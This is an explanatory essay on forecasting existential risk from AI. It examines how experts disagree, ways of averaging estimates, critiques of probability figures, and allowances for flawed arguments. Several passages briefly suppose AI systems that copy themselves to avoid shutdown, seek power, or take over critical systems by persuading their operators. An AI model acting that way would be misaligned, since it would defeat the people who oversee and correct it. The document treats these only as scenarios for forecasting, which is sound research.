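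The split between disagreement among forecasters and doubt within each one varied with the subject and the date. A quarter of the experts predicted that at least 50% of new-drug sales in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, and another quarter predicted 10% or less. Disagreement made up 52% of the variance on that question. For the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, doubt within each forecaster made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030.

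The survey of AI's economic effects in which economists gave rapid AI progress a median probability of 10% used a finer version of the method. Respondents forecast growth separately for rapid and slower progress, so the analysis could also measure how much of the variance came from the difference between these scenarios. In the AI experts' forecasts of GDP growth in 2050, 65% of the variance came from each forecaster's own doubt about growth within a given scenario, 31% from disagreement between forecasters about the same scenario, and only 4% from the difference between scenarios. Learning today how fast AI will progress would therefore remove very little of the experts' uncertainty about growth.

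Disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounted for a larger share of the variance in the AI experts' forecasts for 2050 than for 2030 on all five economic outcomes in the survey. That share rose from 14% to 31% for growth and from about 16% to 62% for labour force participation. If the pattern continues, disagreement will account for an even larger share of the variance in forecasts for 2100.

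Disagreement between forecasters and doubt within each one can both include avoidable and irreducible uncertainty. A forecaster may be unsure about something that a study could settle next month, and two forecasters may disagree because they started from different priors that no study will settle. The share of uncertainty attributed to each source also depends on how honestly forecasters describe their doubt. If each source accounts for half of a panel's total variance and every forecaster then doubles the width of her range without changing her central estimate, the variance within forecasters quadruples and its share rises to 80%.

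### Why the split misleads for a yes-or-no event

For a yes-or-no event, *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives the event a probability *p*, her forecast of *Y* has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p* × (1 − *p*). The variance depends only on *p*, so it doesn't measure how confident she is in that probability. It is 0.16 for a forecaster who is certain that the chance is exactly 20%, and also for one who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0% or 40% and expects to learn next year which is right.

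The method also hides large disagreements about small probabilities. Take two forecasters who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%:

within = (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.0012 × 0.9988) / 2 = 0.0806

between = ((0.20 − 0.0012) / 2)² = 0.0099

Disagreement between the two forecasters accounts for only 11% of the total uncertainty, although one estimate is 167 times the other. Nearly all the rest comes from the first forecaster, who gives the event a 20% chance and so doesn't know whether it will happen. If the second forecaster lowered her estimate a thousandfold, the share from disagreement would still be 11%.

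A logarithmic scale gives a very different picture.

| Two estimates | Ratio | Share of variance between forecasters | Distance in steps of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | 4% | 0.2 |
| 3% and 0.38% | 8 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 20% and 0.12% | 167 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 20% and 0.00012% | 167,000 | 11% | 5.2 |

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. By the variance measure, they disagreed less than two people who put the chance of rain at 60% and 40%. The measure understates the disagreement for a funder, who might spend eight times as much if they accepted the experts' estimate instead of the superforecasters'.

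The logarithmic measure has its own weaknesses. It leaves out answers of zero, and it treats the gap between one in a million and one in a hundred million as equal to the gap between 1% and 100%. It also makes 90% and 99% look almost identical, although the chance of survival is ten times higher at 90%. Using the logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), solves this last problem and makes almost no difference when probabilities are small.

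Doubt within each forecaster can be measured on the same scale only if she says how far her estimate might move. Suppose the two forecasters at 20% and 0.12% each think that further research would typically shift their estimates by a factor of about three, or half a step. By the law of total variance, applied to the logarithms, disagreement between them then accounts for roughly 83% of the total spread, compared with 11% before. LEAP's roughly even split therefore can't be applied to extinction. It comes from questions about amounts, and nobody has published a comparable split for existential risk.

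### Whether argument closes the gap

If disagreement is avoidable, people who exchange evidence should move closer together. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a strong version of this for ideal reasoners. If two people start with the same prior and update it by Bayes' theorem, their probabilities must be equal once they are common knowledge, because each person must treat the other's probability as evidence.

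During the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI went from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times, but Karger and colleagues conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, especially when the outcome would not be known soon enough to embarrass them. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

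The format may be partly to blame. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants later said they were tired by the time the two groups met, and that written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants, whose forecasts for the next 1,000 years appear earlier, were 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, referred by the charitable funder that paid for the project and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours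 on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

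Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes would narrow the gap between the median pair of a worried participant and a sceptic, which was 22.7 percentage points, by about 1.2 points.

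The number is small partly because a consistent forecaster's possible future estimates must average out to her present one. If both sides think a crux is equally likely, and neither would overtake the other, the expected gap in percentage points can't change, so a useful crux has to be one to which the two sides give different probabilities.

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks the METR finding has a 60% chance of occurring. Her estimate would rise to 25% with the finding and fall to 12.5% without it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% gives the finding a 10% chance, and would move to 0.6% with it or about 0.07% without it. If testers don't find the ability, the gap between the two estimates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. If they do, the gap grows to 24 points, but the ratio between the estimates falls from 167 to 42. Whether the forecasters have converged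 in that second case depends on whether their disagreement is measured as a difference or a ratio.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence, so research that answered one group's questions would often not change the other's views. The worried group's best cruxes concerned research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) extended the search for cruxes through interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions arranged in simple networks of probabilities.

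The two groups' estimates had different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that their position requires such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, even when a position requires them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign for an argument. The reply has some force, but the forecasters earned those records on questions where history was a good guide.

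Neither project shows that experts in general can't agree. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and people near the middle might have moved more. Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely produce a winner either. In a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, the most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration*, 2026). All 29 had finished their projects, so the survey missed any collaborations that collapsed.

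Still, two expensive attempts at discussion closed little of the gap. For a decision due within a year or so, it seems right to treat most of this disagreement as irreducible. Over a longer period, experiments on real AI systems look more promising than debate, because the sceptics said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds and theoretical arguments generally wouldn't.

### What the first results settled

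Waiting can also resolve a disagreement, if one side's forecasts turn out more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three AI results besides the one on the Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each result.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
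| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are far from independent, since one general advance could raise all four scores. Treated as a single result, they favour the experts' view by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour it by about 65 to 1.

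The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air by machines, and the experts overestimated it by more.

The groups were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had no clear relation to estimates of the risk by 2100, so the results are little help in judging who is right about extinction. The AI questions tested only the speed of progress, and in the 2023 collaboration both sides already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was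 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Faster progress somewhat supports the earlier date, but it doesn't show whether AI systems will acquire dangerous goals or how well society will respond.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule. These results over three years give no strong reason to trust the panel's forecasts for the next 75.

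More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Three ways to average

While the disagreement lasts, anyone who wants a single headline estimate must choose how to average. Besides the arithmetic mean and the median, a common choice is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back:

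odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

average odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

average probability = average odds / (1 + average odds)

Take again the five answers 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 40%.

| Average | The five answers | If the lowest were 1,000 times lower | If the highest were 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.7% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.22% |

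For the same five opinions, the arithmetic mean is nearly 60 times the geometric mean of odds. A single tiny answer can greatly lower the geometric mean, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero regardless of the other answers.

The arithmetic mean is correct when the answers are rival hypotheses about the chance, exactly one is true, and all are equally likely, as in the earlier example of a 3% and a 0.38% risk. The means for separate threats also add up to the mean for their total, while medians may not. Suppose one forecaster sees a 1% risk from AI and none from engineered disease, another sees the reverse, and a third sees no risk from either. The median for each threat is zero, but the median for the two together is 1%. LEAP reports means for its scenarios because only means are sure to add up to 100%.

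The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when forecasters' estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also fits well with Bayes' theorem. If new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the geometric mean doubles too, which isn't generally true of the odds implied by the arithmetic mean of their probabilities.

No average is right in every case. Suppose an event initially seems 50% likely, and two forecasters with entirely separate evidence each conclude that it has an 80% chance. Together their evidence supports about 94%, but any average of their forecasts is 80%. For existential risk, forecasters share much of their evidence and disagree about how to interpret it, which is closer to the case of rival hypotheses. That favours the arithmetic mean for a reader who finds every forecaster equally credible. Few readers will,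 and if the mean depends on one person's 40%, they should look closely at that person's reasons.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

One of the lowest well-known estimates of the risk from AI results from the choice of average. Bates, a health economist, estimated the risk at 1.6% in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund put the chance of catastrophe, once AGI exists, at 15%, and had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans.

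The essay builds on Carlsmith's six steps. The figure of about 14% quoted earlier covers the first four, and the whole chain gives about 5%. Bates adapted the steps to the Future Fund's question and surveyed 42 people, mostly readers of websites where AI risk is a common topic. They gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The steps included whether safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether a misbehaving system could overpower humanity.

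Bates then drew one answer at random for each step, usually from six different people, and multiplied the six answers. Bates repeated this to get 5,000 possible values for the risk. About half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%.

Low values dominate a product of probabilities because one low estimate can make the product very small, and no other estimate can exceed 100% to offset it. If four steps each have a 60% chance and a fifth has a 10% chance, the product is about 1.3%, and it stays there even if a sixth step is certain.

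Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity sees no sign of aliens. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the galaxy holds ten billion other civilisations or none. The mean number is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. The mean is a poor guide here because the question is how likely zero is.

The comparison does not hold for AI, because the quantity being averaged is already a probability. If a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The typical value is 9%, and three of the four are below 10%. But their arithmetic mean is 25%, so over many such cases the catastrophe would happen a quarter of the time, and insurance premiums based on 9% would not cover the claims.

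Applied to Bates's survey, the different methods give very different headlines.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk, averaged | 23% |
| Average answer to each step, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products | About 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds of each respondent's own product | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products | 1.6% |

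The top two rows also use the geometric mean of odds, which gives a high figure for steps that most people consider nearly certain. If the 5,000 products are possible values for the risk, as the essay treats them, the risk is their arithmetic mean of about 9.7%. Simulation isn't needed to find this mean, because when answers are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the steps' arithmetic means, apart from random variation in the draws.

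Bates acknowledged that almost every respondent thought the risk was higher than 1.6%. When a critic asked how 1.6% could be consistent with their answers to the separate steps, Bates replied that most respondents were wrong because they gave single numbers and ignored their doubt about each one. But doubt about a step doesn't by itself lower its probability. Someone torn between 10% and 90% should answer 50%, which already includes her doubt.

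Bates acknowledges another problem with drawing the answers independently, which is that people who give a low answer to one step tend to give low answers to others. If the two steps in the example always had the same chance, the only possible products would be 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41% instead of 25%. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the geometric mean only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Removing the extreme answers, which came from a few people on each step, had a larger effect and raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

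The chain also assumes that only one AGI is ever built. If ten were built and each independently had a 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 15%.

Bates cared more about the spread around the 1.6% than about the figure itself, and defended the spread with an example about house fires. Suppose a careless electrician wired about a fifth of the houses in a town. Each of those houses has a 50% chance of fire every year, and the others have a 1% chance. A buyer who doesn't know who wired her house faces a risk of about 11%, even though the typical house has a risk of 1%. She should insure it as an 11% risk but also find out who did the wiring, because she would ignore a 1% risk but rewire the house immediately if the risk were 50%. In the same way, finding out whether AI is a low or a high risk could be worth more than refining the average.

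That argument depends on the spread showing what research could discover, which Bates's survey can't establish. A respondent who thinks a step depends on pure chance and one who thinks an experiment would settle it may both answer 50%. The 5,000 products combine such answers without distinguishing them, so their spread measures disagreement between people, not the doubt within each one. To measure that doubt, Bates would have had to ask each respondent how far they expected their answer to move and what evidence would move it.

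## Uncertainty about the future that better surveys cannot remove

Even a perfect survey of what every expert believes about human extinction would not give those experts any new knowledge about the future. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody knows enough about AI to justify any particular figure for the risk of extinction. They republished the essay in October 2026, when such figures were widely reported in the news, and added a preface saying that the estimates are no more rigorous than they were in 2024. They also write there that they object to forecasts of existential risk from AI, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

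In their account, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can point to similar past events, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

### No close reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that the frequency of an outcome in the set can serve as its probability in the new case. An insurer might use the accident rate among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no class is uniquely correct and that similarity is a matter of degree. A driver's estimated risk might vary by 20% depending on the records used, which is precise enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to forecast this way, but Tetlock defends trying. He points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone, which looked unique in 2015, also belonged to broader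 classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements.

Forecasters have proposed estimating the risk of human extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

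The choice of reference class can affect an extinction estimate far more than the quality of the data. Suppose a typical mammal species lasts a million years, and a fifth of the large animals that met human hunters died out within a century. Humanity's chance of dying out in a given century is 1 in 10,000 based on the first class and 20%, or 2,000 times higher, based on the second. Both figures could be accurate for their classes, and better fossil records wouldn't show which class applies to a species about to meet more capable machines.

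### No tested theory

In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that he can do this because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and only the jewel's location is unknown. Holmes doesn't need records of similar crimes because he has a reliable model of the situation.

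Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid impacts are the one existential risk whose probability can be estimated from observations and physics. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a set of calculations that assume a machine with human abilities needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, the calculations would not show whether people would keep control of the machine.

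An untested theory can also make forecasts worse than having no theory. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* reports that existing models of terrorism, when adapted to predict death tolls, wrongly implied that very large attacks were almost impossible. Anyone who relied on them would have badly underestimated future casualties.

### Judgement without a record

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters can rely only on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI could take over critical systems by persuading the people who run them.

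Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's ordinary record, however good, can't show skill at judging tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, one who always states the true probability and one who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities ranging evenly from 0 to 100%, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score under a logarithmic penalty, or about a trillion under a squared penalty.

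These numbers overstate the difficulty, because most of the noise comes from giving the two forecasters different events. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 events would be enough under either penalty, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. An organiser could put together 1,000 questions about unlikely events. Smaller errors in very low probabilities are harder to detect. Someone who gives a 1 in 100,000 chance to events that are really ten times rarer would need to forecast about 300,000 of them before none of them happening counted clearly against her.

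Their stronger objection is that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to extinction. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her. Even 1,000 good forecasts about lightning and plane crashes would be very little evidence of her ability to judge the risk from AI.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

An accurate forecast can still miss important changes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about what form that power would take. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have warned them that customers would want laptops and game consoles.

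Lists of existential risks can fail in the same way. A list drawn up in 1930 would probably have included asteroids and disease but not nuclear weapons or AI. A forecaster today can add a line for "something else", and the rate at which people have discovered new dangers suggests that its probability shouldn't be close to zero. But forecasters can't use that rate to estimate how likely an undiscovered danger is to kill everyone, because no danger has done so yet.

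Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, treat ignorance of the possible outcomes or their causes as a separate category. Analysts with this kind of ignorance can't meaningfully give a probability distribution or even a plausible range. A survey can't fill the gap, because the respondents don't know these outcomes or causes either.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

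A forecast of catastrophe may lead people to prevent it. Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of ending humanity if governments ignore it and a 1% chance if they act, and that they will act only if a trusted panel puts the risk above 5%. If the panel publishes a figure above 5%, governments act and the risk falls to 1%, but with any other figure they do nothing and the risk stays at 10%, so no figure the panel could publish would be correct.

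If governments responded gradually, so that each percentage point published lowered the risk by one point, the panel could publish 5% and be right. Readers might still misunderstand the figure, because it would combine the danger with the response to it. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* warns against citing low forecasts as a reason not to restrict AI, since some of those forecasts surely assume that governments will restrict it.

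The panel could avoid most of this problem by giving conditional forecasts, such as 10% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act. Forecasters can do this fairly easily for asteroids by assuming that no one tries to deflect them. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that it can work for AI, because there is no clear case in which people do nothing. Companies try to make their systems controllable and reliable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions.

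That objection is too strong, because a panel can compare two specific policies, such as a law that requires a licence to train large models and no such law, without having to imagine a world with no safety work. But the panel would still have to guess how companies and rival countries would respond to each policy, and at most one of its two forecasts could ever be compared with what happened.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

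Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that "an expert feels 10% sure" doesn't provide one. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to companies or academics doing so. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, which can apply to an event with no precedent, but this criticism largely fails to address their argument about what governments must justify.

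In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist who writes as Hegemon agrees that there are no cases from which to build a distribution, but sees no harm in giving a number as long as everyone understands that it expresses subjective confidence. Many people won't understand it that way. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, observes that most probabilities the public sees, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. He imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that her portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits that he guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

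Refusing to give numbers doesn't get rid of the judgements behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asks how they can know what restrictions would do if forecasts are so unreliable, and why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. They also come close to giving a figure when they say that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%.

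They do defend one part of this asymmetry, their choice to discuss only reasons why estimates may be too high. They argue that the people who want restrictions are the ones citing high estimates, and so have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Their argument shows that nobody can prove a figure to a sceptic, whether it is 0.01% or 10%.

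### Why 13,000 attacks are not enough

Research on terrorism shows that more data would help less than one might expect. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to find out whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 was a freak event. That attack killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest.

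Small attacks are common and large ones rare, and the numbers fall off in a regular way known as a power law. Among attacks that kill at least 10 people,

share that kill at least *x* people = (*x* / 10)^−(*α* − 1)

The slope *α* measures how quickly larger attacks become rarer. Clauset and Woodard estimated it at 2.4, give or take 0.1. With that slope, about 1 in 25 of these attacks kills at least 100 people, and about 1 in 630 kills at least 1,000. They calculated a 30% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September during the 40 years. Two other curves fitted the data about equally well and gave 19% and 11%, so the attack was not an outlier under any of the three.

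titotal extended a fit of this kind to an attack that kills everyone and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. The formula gives the same answer for a population of 8 billion if terrorists carry out 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the 2007 level, and 8.3% of them kill at least 10 people, which was the average over the previous decade. titotal advised readers not to take the figure very seriously, partly because the slope had varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Clauset and Woodard say only that it varied somewhat. The table keeps everything else the same and changes the slope.

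| Slope | Chance that a terrorist attack kills everyone within 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2.3 | 22 in a billion |
| 2.4 | 3 in a billion |
| 2.5 | 0.4 in a billion |
| 3 | 1 in 80 trillion |

The top row's slope of 1.5 is not realistic. It implies that about 1 in 17 attacks that kill at least ten people would kill at least as many as died in New York, and the share in the historical record is far smaller. But even varying the slope only from 2.3 to 2.5 changes the estimate by a factor of 60.

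That last part of the uncertainty is avoidable in principle. With ten times as many attacks on record, the margin of 0.1 would shrink to about 0.03 and the factor of 60 to about 4. But no number of past attacks can show whether the slope will stay the same, or whether the line continues as far as an attack that kills everyone, which would be about 3 million times deadlier than the one on New York. titotal notes that if the true line curves down even slightly, the probability could be at least a thousand times lower. It could also be higher if someone invents a weapon unlike any in the data.

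In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), the statistician Gentry White gives an example of how history can mislead. Anyone who relied only on past data in 1864 would have expected no US presidents to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three.

In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) reply that the pattern is strikingly regular even though individual attacks depend on chance and circumstance. They take this regularity as a sign that the frequency of small attacks can give accurate estimates for large ones. Data from before September 2001 alone gave a similar probability for an attack the size of 9/11, which is some evidence for their view, but that test extrapolated by a factor of about six, not 3 million.

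A new project that Harford describes, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, applies the same idea to AI. AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the death of 10% of humanity. They put the chance of the largest below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts for smaller disasters, which is an advantage over most estimates. Extrapolating from them to extinction will still depend on whether large AI disasters have the same causes as small ones.

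### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake, and for very small risks the chance of a mistake can matter more than the result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument behind the calculation is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so

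P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose the report says one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were flawed. Then

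P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

This is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe happened, there would be a 99% chance that the argument was flawed.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not unreasonably high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

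"Probing the Improbable" divides serious flaws in scientific arguments into three kinds. In a calculation error, the method is right but the sums are wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model error leaves out something the theory covers. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In a theory error, the background science is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from inside.

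The formula also allows for flaws that make the true risk lower than the calculated one, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. For moderate risks the effect is small and can go either way. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. If each group thought there was a 10% chance that its own reasoning was flawed and the other group's estimate was right, the superforecasters' figure would rise to 0.64% and the experts' would fall to 2.7%. Self-doubt should therefore move people with very low estimates proportionally more than people with high ones.

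Some of this uncertainty is avoidable, because other people can repeat the calculation or find a separate argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000. Uncertainty about the risk if every argument fails is much harder to reduce, because there would be no argument left to estimate it with.

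### The collider cases

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Some feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more strange matter. An influential analysis put this risk below 2 in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that similar collisions happen naturally in space, and if they were dangerous, stars would explode more often than they do.

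The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found that the safety case did not account for the anthropic shadow when it used the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions were harmless. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw in the argument did not mean that the danger was real.

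The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was black holes. Its safety report gave several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Black holes as small as the collider could make should evaporate at once. If they didn't, any danger they posed should also have come from naturally produced ones. If they were stable, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones produced naturally would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

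Ord and colleagues praised this design but did not think it was enough. The world's population was then 6.5 billion, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of a disaster that killed everyone had to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case was only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

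That seems too cautious. A mistake in a safety report only leaves readers with what they would have believed without the report; it doesn't make black holes dangerous. A reader who has never seen a safety case still has little reason to think the collider has a 1 in 700 chance of destroying the planet. Ord and colleagues are right that this judgement needs support, but their main argument for the opposite judgement is that nobody has much idea what the number should be.

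### From "I know little" to "the probability can't be tiny"

People often reason the same way about other risks. They know very little about a danger, so they think it would be overconfident to give it a very low probability. titotal calls this humility bias and gives the example of a man asked for the chance of a major eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. He knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks 99% certainty would be arrogant, so he answers 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower.

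The rule also contradicts itself. Suppose someone knows nothing about 30 threats and gives each a 5% chance of being the one that ends humanity this century. Those probabilities add up to 150%. She could lower each to 3%, but a longer list would cause the same problem. Knowing nothing about a threat can't justify a minimum probability for every threat, because there is no limit to the number of threats a person can know nothing about.

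Estimates of tiny probabilities can be reliable. Ord and colleagues cite the remark that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. In a lottery, people know every possible outcome and have good reason to treat them as equally likely.

Under the argument-failure formula, the inference is valid only if the low figure depends on an argument that could well be wrong and the catastrophe has a reasonable chance of happening if the argument is wrong. The second condition requires some account of how the catastrophe would come about. Ord and colleagues use this condition to explain why their method doesn't imply that people should avoid dropping pencils. Nobody can prove that a falling pencil won't destroy the world, but no known mechanism connects the two, and holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe.

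AI is clearly a more plausible cause of extinction than a pencil. Forecasters on both sides of the debate can describe how a very capable system with the wrong aims might do enormous harm, even if they disagree about how likely each step is. So someone who gives extinction from AI a one in a billion chance needs an extremely reliable argument. This reasoning rules out the very lowest estimates but doesn't help much in choosing between 0.1% and 10%.

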